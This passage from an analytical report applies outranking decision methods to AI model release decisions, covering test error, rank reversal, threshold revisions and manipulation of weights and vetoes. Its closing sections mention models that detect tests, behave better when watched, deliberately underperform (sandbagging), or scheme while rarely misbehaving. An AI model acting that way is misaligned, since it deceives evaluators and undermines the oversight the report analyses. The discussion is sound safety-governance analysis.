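A board could vary the weights as well as the veto margin in the worked release decision. With a cyber score of 60, the weight supporting general release is 1 minus the cyber weight. If the directors agree that the cyber weight lies between 0.20 and 0.30, support is at least the required 0.7 and the model qualifies for general release. If one director wants 0.35, support could fall to 0.65 and the result becomes "general or restricted release". The directors then need to settle the weight, but they can still leave the veto margin unsettled between 15 and 25 points.

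Dias and Clímaco offer two ways to combine the members' views. The group can use only the values that every member accepts, or it can calculate each member's results separately and keep every class that appears in any of them. The second way suits a release decision better when directors disagree strongly, because it doesn't discard the most cautious director's values.

Testing only the range of the experts' first answers can leave out values they may settle on after discussion. In the quarry study by Bottero and colleagues, the experts later agreed on a weight for profitability that was outside that range. Wider ranges avoid this, but if they are too wide, every class becomes possible and the analysis no longer helps with the decision.

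### Errors in tests of AI models

Much of the error in an AI test comes from the limited number of tasks. If a model passes about half of a set of independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The table applies Roy and colleagues' rule to two options tested on the same number of tasks.

| Number of tasks | Margin of error (points) | q | p |
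|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 400 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The margin is smaller when a model passes nearly all or nearly none of the tasks. Even so, small tests support only coarse distinctions. On a test with 20 items, like the one OpenAI built from flaws in the V8 browser component, one option would have to lead by 44 points before the rule counted the lead as a clear preference. ELECTRE also requires the veto threshold v to be at least as large as the preference threshold p, so v could not be below 44 points.

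A sorting rule compares a model with a fixed limit, which has no margin of error. By the same reasoning, q is then zero and p is one margin of error, or 22 points for a 20-task test. This p is still larger than the 20-point veto margin in the worked release decision.

When q and p are based on a test's error, a worse test leads to larger thresholds and a more lenient release rule. These thresholds can help either site when planners compare two, but they help only the model when a developer compares it with a safety limit, because a score slightly below the limit still counts in the model's favour. A developer that wants to release a model therefore has less reason to improve its tests.

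The remedy is to allow for error in the score. A developer could enter the lowest plausible safety score, as *EnterpriseVal* recommends for business software, and set q and p close to zero on that criterion. If the developer also kept large thresholds, it would subtract the error from the score and then add it back.

Adding more tasks reduces only random error. A test can systematically understate a dangerous ability because the testers used the model badly or because the model deliberately performed below its ability, as Astra could when testers told it to. More tasks of the same kind wouldn't reveal this error. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored five of twelve companies zero on explaining how their tests match what a real attacker could get out of a model.

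A model's score also depends on the choice of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, although both measure how well a model exploits software flaws. Random error can't explain a gap of almost 58 points. The tests set different tasks, and someone has to decide which is closer to the harm that the criterion covers. A score of 100% also doesn't show how much more the model could do.

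### Too few past releases to learn from

Dias and Mousseau infer the lender's thresholds from companies she has already judged. It would be hard for an outsider to infer a developer's thresholds from its past releases in the same way, because full ELECTRE TRI needs at least 31 numbers for five criteria and three classes, and the relevant record is short. OpenAI's record for models with Critical cyber ability begins with Astra in September 2026. Older releases are poor substitutes because the models were less dangerous and were tested differently.

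In addition, most of the public examples are releases. A release can show that v is at least a certain size, because the company accepted the model's scores. Only a refusal can show that v is below a certain size, and a company may never publish the scores of a model it held back. Astra comes closest to providing both, since OpenAI restricted work on it in August and released it in September, but an outsider would need comparable safeguard scores from both dates to work out the limit.

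Even a long record would show only what the company has done. If commercial pressure had led it to release models it should have held back, the inferred thresholds would preserve those mistakes.

Invented cases are a better source. A board could compare profiles that differ on only one or two criteria, which Dias and Mousseau recommend because people find them easier to compare. The profiles could also include bad models that no company would admit to having built. Directors may be stricter about an imaginary model than about one that their company has spent a year training, which is a reason to collect their answers before the real scores arrive.

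### How well developers define their thresholds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI first published in December 2025, graded the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers made the initial assessments and two others reviewed all the scores. Each score was one of seven values between 0% (no mention) and 100% (the highest possible standard), and each company's total was a weighted average of its scores. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

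The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored lower. Several companies described the outcomes they wanted to prevent. xAI, for instance, named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But none said what probability of such an outcome would be unacceptable or explained how it had chosen its tolerance.

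Because the total is a weighted average, Anthropic could come first overall despite a very low score for risk tolerance. Small differences in the totals also mean little, because scores on a single criterion move in steps of 10 to 25 points. OpenAI was one point behind Anthropic. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The grades measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and a company could get a good grade for a clearly stated threshold that is far too high. Some of the policies have also changed. Anthropic's grade is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced, while OpenAI's is for the latest published version of its Preparedness Framework.

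Vague tolerances make it hard to see when a company relaxes its standards. The researchers report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. This doesn't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had included them.

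The grades for safeguards matter most for a veto. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help. Without such a limit, a developer has no point from which to measure a veto margin.

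## Testing whether the result depends on which options are listed

Even after a board has settled its criteria, weights and thresholds, the result can depend on which options are listed. Adding or removing one option can change the order of two others, even though their scores stay the same. This is called rank reversal. It matters for release decisions because whoever drafts the list has some choice in how to divide the options. For example, a developer could list vetted access as one option or as three with different vetting rules.

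### A reversal in PROMETHEE II

Suppose a developer compares three options on two criteria. Option a is general release, b is vetted access with strong checks, and c is vetted access with weaker checks and a slower application process. On benefit to users, which has a weight of 0.55, the options rank a, b, c from best to worst. On protection against misuse, which has a weight of 0.45, they rank b, c, a. The developer uses PROMETHEE II with its simplest preference function, which gives a criterion's full weight to whichever of two options is better on it, however small the difference.

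| Comparison | Weight for the first option | Weight for the second option | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a with b | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| a with c | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| b with c | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

An option's net flow is its average balance against the others. The net flows are 0.10 for a, 0.45 for b and −0.55 for c, so b, vetted access with strong checks, wins. But c is worse than b on both criteria, so an analyst might well delete it. Only the comparison between a and b would then remain, and a, general release, would win by 0.10 to −0.10.

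The order changes because each net flow averages comparisons with every listed option. Option b beats c completely, while a beats c only narrowly, so c's presence helps b much more than a. With n options on the list, the gap between a and b is:

net flow of a − net flow of b = [2 × balance of a against b + D] / (n − 1)

D is the sum, over all the other options, of a's balance against that option minus b's. In the example, the gap is (0.20 − 0.90) / 2 = −0.35. The direct comparison counts twice and each of the other options counts once, so the other options on a long list can together outweigh it.

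This can happen even when the direct comparison is not close. If benefit had a weight of 0.8 and protection 0.2, a would beat b by 0.60. Adding one inferior variant of b would not change the order, but adding three would produce a tie, and adding four would put b ahead.

### When PROMETHEE II cannot reverse a pair

Mareschal, De Smet and Nemery (2008), in *Rank reversal in the PROMETHEE II method*, show that rank reversal is equivalent to "pairwise rank reversal", in which a ranking contradicts the direct comparison of two options. A pair has only one direct comparison, so if the rankings from two lists of options put the pair in opposite orders, at least one ranking must contradict that comparison.

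Reversals also require the two options to have similar net flows, a finding that *A new threshold for the detection of possible rank reversal occurrences* (Dejaegere and De Smet, 2022) credits to Mareschal and colleagues and, later, to Verly and De Smet. In the formula above, adding or removing one option changes the expression in brackets by at most 2, so it cannot reverse a net-flow gap larger than 2 / (n − 1). This limit is 1.00 with three options, far above the gap of 0.35 in the example, and about 0.22 with ten. It doubles if two options may be added or removed. Dejaegere and De Smet propose a stricter threshold.

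Two other conditions rule out reversal, provided that the weights and preference functions stay fixed. One is that a is at least as good as b on every criterion. Then a does at least as well as b against any third option, so a cannot rank below b, whatever other options are listed.

The other is that preference grows in a straight line over the whole scale, with an indifference threshold of zero and a preference threshold of 100 points on a 100-point scale. Then if a beats b by 0.2 and b beats c by 0.3, a must beat c by 0.5, so a third option adds no information about the first two. In the release example the balances don't add up this way, because a beats b by 0.10 and b beats c by 1.00, but a beats c by only 0.10. Mareschal and colleagues prove that net flows are the scores that fit the pairwise comparisons most closely, measured by squared errors. When no scores fit exactly, the best-fitting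 scores depend on which comparisons are included.

With the straight-line setting, PROMETHEE II ranks options in the same order as a weighted sum. The developer would avoid reversals but would have to accept full compensation between criteria.

*Evaluating the Promethee ii Ranking Quality* (Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet, 2025) looked for possible reversals in the data behind five published indices. The share at risk was 23% for the Human Development Index, 30% for a world university ranking, 49% for an environmental index, 53% for an index of links between Asia and Europe, and 65% for the World Happiness Report. The article describes these figures as shares of options in one place and as shares of pairs in another. The figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the threshold used to detect possible reversals also flags some that cannot happen.

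In the same article, Coquelet and colleagues propose a warning sign that a developer could calculate from a single ranking. This is the share of all pairwise preference that cancels out when opposing preferences are subtracted from each other. It was 3% for the Human Development Index, whose four criteria mostly agree, and 46% for the happiness data. In the release example it is 60%, because 1.8 of the 3.0 points of preference cancel out. They found that higher values tended to go with more possible reversals, but they give no level above which a ranking should be distrusted.

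### Tests of ELECTRE II and III

Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, put ELECTRE II and III through three tests:

1. Replace an option other than the best with a worse one. The best option should stay the same.
2. Split the problem into pairs and rank each pair separately. If a beats b and b beats c, then a should beat c.
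3. If the pairs pass that test, combine them into one order. It should match the original ranking.

The PROMETHEE II example fails the first of these tests. If c's misuse protection falls below a's, a overtakes b by 0.55 to 0.45, even though only c, the worst option, has changed.

Wang and Triantaphyllou ran the tests on random problems with 3 to 21 options and up to 31 criteria for ELECTRE II or 61 for ELECTRE III. They used 10,000 problems for each combination of sizes. On the first test, their charts show failure rates below 20% for ELECTRE II and below 25% for ELECTRE III. The rates generally rose with the number of options, while adding criteria raised them at first and then lowered them.

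The second test was much harder to pass. For some numbers of criteria, the pairwise rankings of seven or nine options almost never formed a consistent order, so Wang and Triantaphyllou found enough problems for the third test only with three, five or seven options. Failure on the first test did not predict failure on either of the others.

They also tested ten published applications. Six failed the first test, nine failed the second, and the only one that qualified for the third failed it. The Oulu waste study, which used ELECTRE III to compare 22 systems, failed the first two.

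Random scores are a poor model of real decisions, in which criteria are often related, but the published cases failed the first test more often than the random ones, perhaps partly because they were tested more times. Each random problem had one replacement, whereas Wang and Triantaphyllou report several outcomes for some of the published cases, which suggests that they tried more than one replacement in those cases.

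Wang and Triantaphyllou also counted partial changes as failures. In one of their cases, ELECTRE II compared five sites for a wastewater plant in Galway, Ireland, on seven criteria and ranked site 2 first and site 5 second. When they lowered site 3's score by one point on every criterion, sites 2 and 5 tied for first, so a planner who had chosen site 2 could still have defended the choice.

In the Galway case, sites 2 and 5 did not outrank each other before or after the change. Site 2 originally came first only because it outranked site 3, while site 5 did not. Once site 3 had dropped to the level of a weaker site, the procedure removed both of these sites together and had no remaining basis for separating sites 2 and 5.

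Wang and Triantaphyllou attribute most reversals to this ranking step, called distillation. Reversals also occur because some parameters depend on which options are listed. ELECTRE II, as they applied it, divides each disadvantage by the largest difference between any two listed options on any criterion, and ELECTRE III sets its temporary cutting levels using the credibilities of all the remaining options.

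They say that a multiplicative form of the analytic hierarchy process, a method based on ratios between options, passes all three tests. In the published cases, it usually ranked the same option first as ELECTRE did, but ordered the others differently. It has no veto, and it cannot handle scores of zero, which ruled out two of the ten cases.

### Whether a reversal is a fault

*A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities"* (Figueira and Roy, 2009), a reply to Wang and Triantaphyllou, accepted that the tests had identified some limitations of ELECTRE II and III but defended a different interpretation of the results. The 2010 survey by Figueira and colleagues sets out the argument. When two options change places, the analyst learns that the comparison between them was not robust, perhaps because the data are too poor or the thresholds too uncertain to support a firm order. A method that always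 gives a stable order may do so by treating rough numbers as exact. On this view, there is no true ranking for decision aiding to discover, so a change in the ranking isn't an error.

The Galway case supports Figueira and colleagues, because site 2's lead over site 5 was fragile and the tie was arguably the more accurate result. They also note that Roy showed in 1973 that reversals could occur with outranking relations, although Wang and Triantaphyllou believed they were the first to report them for ELECTRE.

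Poor information can't explain every reversal. In the PROMETHEE II example, the developer knows exactly how the options compare on both criteria. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, one option clearly wins the direct comparison, but adding four inferior variants reverses the ranking.

The defence also assumes that someone notices the reversal. A planner who ran ELECTRE II once on the Galway data would have seen site 2 in first place, with no sign that its lead depended on site 3. If a reversal is useful information about robustness, an analyst has to test for it and should report the affected options as unresolved.

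Figueira and colleagues add that many real decisions involve a small, easily identified set of options, so there is little reason to change the list. The list for a release decision is less settled, because a developer planning a staged release like Astra's could add another stage or tier of users at any time.

### Arrow's theorem

Reversals are related to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. With three or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet all four of these conditions: it always produces a complete and consistent ranking, it follows any unanimous preference, no single voter dictates the result, and the order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two. In an outranking method, criteria take the place of voters, and Bouyssou notes that researchers have studied the connection in depth. ELECTRE's pairwise test meets the last condition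 if its thresholds are fixed, but it does not always produce a complete and consistent ranking. Majority preferences can form a cycle, and Figueira and colleagues cite a calculation that this happens half the time with 25 voters and 11 candidates. Distillation and PROMETHEE II turn the pairwise results into a ranking, but they fail the last condition. The theorem does not apply to a weighted sum, which uses the sizes of differences as well as the order of options, but the developer must then put every criterion on a common scale and accept compensation.

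A better ranking formula is therefore unlikely to remove the problem as long as outranking works like a vote. Dejaegere (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about PROMETHEE II from a set of axioms that define its net flows. The axioms give third options an explicit role in the comparison of any two, so reversal is inherent in the method.

### Fixed profiles and moving ones

Sorting does not depend on which options are listed, because it compares each option with class limits rather than with other options. In the worked release decision, the model with a cyber score of 48 would still qualify for restricted release but not general release if the developer added ten other models to the list or deleted all the others.

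This holds only while the limits stay fixed. Suppose the developer sets the cyber limit for general release at the median safeguard score of its rivals' public models. Three rivals score 80, 70 and 60, so the limit is 70 and a score below 50 triggers the veto. A fourth company then releases a model that scores 40, which lowers the median to 65 and the veto line to 45. The developer's model still scores 48, but that is now above the veto line, and the other four criteria already give enough support for general release. The weak competitor has changed the decision much as option c did, and the competitor clauses in current policies can have a similar effect.

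A developer may have good reason to consider its rivals' safeguards, since they show what is practical. It could set the limit at 70 or the rivals' median, whichever is higher. Adding a stronger rival to the comparison could then raise the limit, but no change in the list of rivals could bring it below 70.

Rescaling the scores also brings the dependence back, even in a weighted sum. Take two options scored on benefit, with a weight of 0.55, and misuse protection, with a weight of 0.45. The first scores 90 and 40, and the second scores 50 and 70. On fixed scales the first leads the second by 67.5 to 59, whatever other options are listed. Suppose an analyst instead rescales each criterion so that the best listed option gets 100 and the worst gets 0. With only these two options, the first still leads, by 55 to 45. Adding a third option that scores 10 and 40 puts the second ahead by 72.5 to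 55, because the third option's low benefit score widens the range of that scale and shrinks the first option's advantage on benefit.

Sorting may also leave several release plans in the same class. If the developer uses PROMETHEE II or ELECTRE III to choose among them, that choice can again depend on which plans are listed, so it needs its own test.

### A test procedure

Before running the tests, the developer should fix every scale, threshold and class limit without reference to the listed options. Otherwise a changed result could come from a changed parameter. The tests are then:

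1. **Add a dominated variant.** For each option that might win, add a version that is worse on every criterion and rank the list again. Run this once with small differences and once with differences larger than the preference threshold, because a variant that is only three points worse may count as equal.
2. **Delete each option in turn.** Removing a losing option should not change the winner. Removing the winner should leave the others in the same order.
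3. **Split the problem into pairs.** Rank each pair separately, check whether the results run in a circle, and compare them with the full ranking.

The table applies these tests to the PROMETHEE II example. Option d is a variant of general release which option a dominates, since d has fewer features and weaker filters. Option d still scores higher than b and c on benefit.

| Options ranked | a | b | c | d | Winner |
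|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.55 | | b |
| a, b, c, d | 0.40 | 0.27 | −0.40 | −0.27 | a |
| a, b | 0.10 | −0.10 | | | a |
| a, c | 0.10 | | −0.10 | | a |
| b, c | | 1.00 | −1.00 | | b |

The full ranking is b, a, c, but adding d or deleting c puts a first. Ranking the options in pairs gives a consistent order of a, b, c, which contradicts the full ranking. The order of a and b therefore depends on which options are listed, though both rank ahead of c in every test that includes it.

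Each test can detect a dependence that the others miss. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and six inferior variants of b on the list, b leads, even after any one variant is deleted, but a wins when a and b are compared directly. Conversely, a full ranking that agrees with every pairwise comparison can still change when one option is deleted, because the ranking of the shorter list may contradict one of those comparisons.

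A developer that wants a more demanding test can look for the options most likely to reverse a ranking. Coquelet, Dejaegere and De Smet (2023) analyse which third options can reverse the order of a given pair under PROMETHEE II, and raise the possibility of constructing such options. Someone could also use that knowledge to manipulate a ranking. De Smet extends the deletion test by ranking many samples of the options and estimating how often one option finishes ahead of another. In the example, a finishes ahead of b in one of the two lists that contain both, and behind b in the other. Because the samples come from the original list, this method can't account for an option that nobody thought to include.

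If two options change places in any test, the developer should show the board how they compare directly, including any veto, and treat them as incomparable until the board decides. A full check of ten options takes at most 20 rankings with a variant added (two for each option), 10 rankings with an option removed, and 45 pairwise comparisons. A computer can run these in seconds.

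## Preventing manipulation of scores, weights and thresholds

Adding an option to the list can unintentionally change a ranking. An executive who wants a particular model released could deliberately add options to change the ranking, or adjust the weights, vetoes, thresholds or scores. They would rarely need to lie, because most of the numbers in an outranking rule are judgements, and they could usually find a respectable argument for the judgement that suits them.

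No frontier developer is known to use an outranking rule, so nobody has a record of one being manipulated to release a model. The evidence comes from mathematical studies of the methods and from how developers have handled their existing thresholds.

### Adding options to the list

Roland, De Smet and Verly (2012) asked whether someone could put a chosen option first in a PROMETHEE II ranking by adding artificial options. They studied a simplified version, the Copeland score, which is the number of options an option beats minus the number that beat it. They proposed a linear program to test whether additions can put a given option first, and used simulations to estimate how often this is possible.

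In an invented example of how such additions work, three criteria have equal weight, and one option beats another if it scores higher on more of them. "Monitoring" means the developer's ability to see what users are doing.

| Option | Benefit | Misuse protection | Monitoring | Copeland score, first two options | Copeland score, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 90 | 40 | 40 | −1 | 1 |
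| Vetted access | 50 | 80 | 60 | 1 | −1 |
| Extra option 1 | 71 | 30 | 70 | | 0 |
| Extra option 2 | 70 | 30 | 71 | | 0 |

Vetted access beats general release when they are the only options. The two extra options, which might be open releases with fewer features, weaker filters and closer monitoring, each lose to general release but beat vetted access. Adding them puts general release first, even if every score in the table is honest. No option is better than either of them on all three criteria, so a rule that removed only dominated options would not remove them.

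The tests for rank reversal would expose this, because general release still loses the direct comparison with vetted access, and deleting either extra option produces a three-way tie. An auditor can also use the analysis by Coquelet and colleagues to find third options that would reverse a given pair. If only an absurd option would change the winner, the board has less to worry about. Dejaegere and De Smet's threshold shows which pairs are close enough to need this check.

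The developer should also close the list of options before anyone scores them and record who proposed each one. Asking each proposer whether the company would really carry out the option should remove most padding. If a serious new option turns up late, the board can see the rankings with and without it.

### Choosing weights and dividing criteria

*Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is about people who set weights to get the ranking they want. It defines an option's "ranking range" as the places the option can reach as the weights vary, and uses optimisation to find the weights that would put it in a chosen place.

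In the first release example, vetted access won the weighted sum if misuse protection had more than about a third of the weight, and general release won if it had less, with the other weights kept in the same proportions to each other. Anyone who had seen the scores could pick the winner by arguing for a misuse protection weight of 30% or 40%, and either figure would sound reasonable.

Dong and colleagues found that ordered weighted averaging resists this better than an ordinary weighted average. It assigns weights by rank, from an option's worst score to its best, rather than by criterion. Suppose the lowest of the four scores gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.2 each. Vetted access then wins 62 to 60, and nobody can help general release by arguing that misuse protection matters less. Supporters of general release could still argue for equal weights, under which it wins 72.5 to 63.75.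 The method also treats a low revenue score as seriously as a low biosecurity score, which few boards would want.

In a group, the manipulator has to change other people's minds. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost*, assign a cost to each revision of a member's weights and look for the lowest-cost revisions that produce the desired ranking. If one director's preferred cyber weight of 0.35 is all that prevents general release of the model with a cyber score of 60, persuading that director to accept 0.30 would be enough. To an outsider, this looks the same as honest deliberation. The quarry experts also moved a weight beyond any value they had first proposed, apparently for good reasons. The board can at least settle the weights before it knows the scores, and record why anyone changed their mind.

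Splitting a criterion into several changes the weights less visibly. Suppose a model passes every limit for general release in the worked decision except those for alignment evidence and weight security, on which it scores 60. Its supporting weight is 0.65, below the required 0.7, so it gets restricted release. If someone replaces "benefit" with three criteria (benefit to consumers, to businesses and to researchers), gives each the old weight of 0.15, and rescales all the weights to total 1, a model that scores well on all three sees its support rise to 0.73 and qualifies for general release. Fixing the total weight of each group of criteria prevents this, because benefit then keeps 0.15 however many parts it has.

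Merging criteria can remove a veto. A model with a cyber score of 48 and a biology score of 92 fails the cyber veto. If the developer merges the two criteria into "misuse safeguards" and averages the scores, the result is 70, which meets the limit for general release. Averaging lets the high biology score compensate for the low cyber score, which the veto was meant to prevent. A merged criterion should therefore take the lower of the two scores.

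Developers do redraw their categories. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a category called model autonomy, which the company split into three in 2025. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved the other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, to a list for further research, along with nuclear and radiological threats. It dropped persuasion from the framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated known chemical and biological weapons from new ones. It also removed nuclear and radiological risks, as well as references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals but suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to cause catastrophes.

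These changes are not evidence of manipulation. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports an independent researcher's view that this risk is hard to evaluate before release. Splitting a category does not give it extra votes if each category triggers its own safeguards. Removing a category matters much more because it also removes the trigger for those safeguards.

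OpenAI now publishes five conditions for tracking a risk, which makes it harder to defend removing one arbitrarily. But one condition is that the company can measure the capability. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe, yet does not track them, partly because researchers cannot fully study them without classified information. A developer could lose a veto criterion this way simply because nobody had built a test for it. It would be safer to keep the criterion and give it a cautious default score until a test exists.

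### Using a veto to block everything, or nothing

In the worked decision, whoever controls the cyber score can deny any model general release by scoring it 49, or keep it inside the company by scoring it 24, however well it scores on the other criteria. A veto is meant to work this way, but it lets one cautious, mistaken or self-interested person overrule the rest of the company on a release.

OpenAI has deliberately not given its Safety Advisory Group the power to stop a release. Both versions of its framework state that the group cannot "filibuster", because the company's leadership can decide without it. This prevents a small committee from stopping a release by refusing to finish its work, but it also means that the people closest to the evidence cannot stop one.

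A developer can keep the veto but limit any one scorer's power by having three people score the criterion separately and using the median. If two give 60 and 62 and the third gives zero, the median is 60 and the model avoids the veto, whereas an average of 41 would block it. The median also protects against an inflated score. Scores of 46, 48 and 90 have a median of 48 and an average of 61.

Making a veto ineffective is easier than abusing one. The model with a cyber score of 48 got restricted release because it was 22 points below the limit of 70, which exceeded the veto margin of 20. If the developer widens the margin to 25, the veto applies only to scores below 45. The same model then gets general release, because the other four criteria already carry 0.75 of the weight.

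The same edit also changes the lower limit. With a margin of 20, a score below 25 ruled out any external release. With a margin of 25, only a score below 20 does, so a model that scores 20 moves from no external release to restricted release. At a margin of 45 or more, no cyber score could veto restricted release, although the policy would still list a cyber veto.

The table gives the smallest change to each number that would win general release for the model that scores 48.

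| Number | Original value | Value that gives general release |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber score | 48 | 50 |
| Veto margin | 20 | 22 |
| Cyber limit for general release | 70 | 68 |
| Cyber weight | 0.25 | None |
| Majority level | 0.7 | None |

Changing the weights or the majority level cannot overturn a working veto, so anyone trying to manipulate the result would have to change one of the other three numbers. A developer should publish a table like this with each decision, so that an auditor can see where a two-point change would alter the result and check that number. The policy should also state the veto line, "below 50", beside the margin, because readers will notice a change from 50 to 45 more easily than a change to a technical parameter.

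### Revising thresholds as models approach them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. A model rated medium for biological weapons could help experts make a known threat, while one rated high could help anyone with basic training. OpenAI (2025) still described the medium limit as current on 7 February 2025, but on 15 April the company replaced it with the present rule, which lets it deploy a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

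The two rules are more alike than their wording suggests. The 2023 rule also let OpenAI deploy a model rated high before safeguards, provided that the safeguards lowered the rating, and it counted limiting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard. The main difference is that the later rule dropped the named level that safeguards had to reach.

One reason OpenAI gave was that the low and medium levels had played no operational part in its work. Another was that its method of rating safeguards, which was to rerun the capability tests on the safeguarded model, was flawed. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agrees that the method was flawed, because a safeguarded model refuses most direct requests and so looks safe even if a determined user can trick it. But Stein-Perlman calls the new standard very vague, since "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would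 be the right requirement for any level of danger. OpenAI now relies on a better kind of evidence but has dropped its definite limit.

Some changes made the policy stricter. In 2023, one route to a critical cyber rating required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for many well-defended critical systems, so a model can reach the rating more easily. OpenAI also added safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use.

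Critics were more concerned about where OpenAI's policy was heading. Goldman and Kahn quote Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who welcomed the update but objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told them that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their systems came close to posing them. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

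A company learns the most about a threshold's faults when a model gets close to it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving it. Both honest correction and evasion would produce late revisions, so timing alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Anthropic's change was larger. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025, restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026 because of the collective action problem. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives an account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

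Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers once that happened, and Karnofsky believed the company could not achieve this in time without pausing development or doing something close to it. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

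Karnofsky has a stake in this account, since the pressure is an argument for a change Karnofsky had promoted, and outsiders cannot check the claim that nobody gave in to it. Still, the account is plausible, and it supports the objection that a veto with severe consequences discourages honest findings. Anthropic responded by removing the automatic consequence. It could instead have let people whom the consequence would not affect make the finding. A sorting rule also reduces the pressure somewhat, because a bad score first leads to restricted release, not a halt to development.

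Karnofsky describes a second difficulty, which is that a developer may be unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because its evidence no longer adequately supported calling the risk low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer whose veto applies whenever it cannot rule out danger may have to defend that veto for a long time without proof that it was needed.

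Anthropic had also loosened parts of the policy earlier, according to the change log for version 3.0. In October 2024 it stopped using tests specified in advance, arguing that such tests can miss new risks or be too cautious. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, to give staff time to improve their methods. In May 2025, the month it activated the stronger protections, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

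Anthropic's stated reason was that the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk. Karnofsky adds that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Only the first reason would justify relaxing a veto, because a veto is supposed to apply when a developer cannot meet the standard in time.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In a second post, Mowshowitz writes that many people had relied on these promises when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, that rigid commitments can bind a company to actions that turn out to be bad for safety, and that people should judge each revision on its merits. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic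 did not lower its existing safeguards.

Judging a revision on its merits is reasonable, but outsiders need a way to do it. Anthropic's change log lists what changed and often why, but not which release decisions the revision would have changed. The policy also does not guarantee advance notice, because Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

A developer could adopt two rules to fill these gaps. Under the first, a stricter threshold would apply at once, while a looser one would apply only to models that the developer had not yet begun to test. Under the second, the developer would publish each model's class under both the old and new versions for a year after any change. If it had widened the cyber veto margin from 20 to 25, its next report might list a model as "restricted release under the old margin, general release under the new one", and the developer would have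 to justify the change to readers who could see its effect. Sometimes the old threshold will be plainly wrong and the delay will hold back a safe model, in which case the board can make a public exception.

### Distorting the scores

Developers usually test their own models, so they can change the result through the scores without changing any threshold. Suppose a model needs 50 on a cyber test to avoid a veto, and its scores on repeated runs vary around 48 with a standard deviation of 3 points. One run has about a 25% chance of reaching 50, but the best of five has about a 77% chance. A team that found a technical reason to rerun the test after each disappointing result would probably get its model past the veto. The developer should fix the number of runs beforehand and report all of them.

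The model can distort the scores too. Anthropic warned in version 3.0 of its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do. Such suspicion makes test results a weaker basis for predicting how the model will behave in use, even though it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

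These distortions usually favour release. Unusually good behaviour during testing raises the alignment score, and hidden ability lowers the estimated risk. In the worked decision, the model with a cyber score of 60 lost general release when its alignment score fell from 75 to 69, so a six-point gain from such behaviour could decide the outcome.

OpenAI's framework lists deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) as a subject for research. It suggests either finding test methods that overcome the problem or assuming a cautious upper bound for the model's ability. The equivalent for alignment is to enter a cautious lower bound. Stein-Perlman doubts that behavioural tests can give strong evidence about alignment, because a scheming model could misbehave so rarely that no test would catch it.

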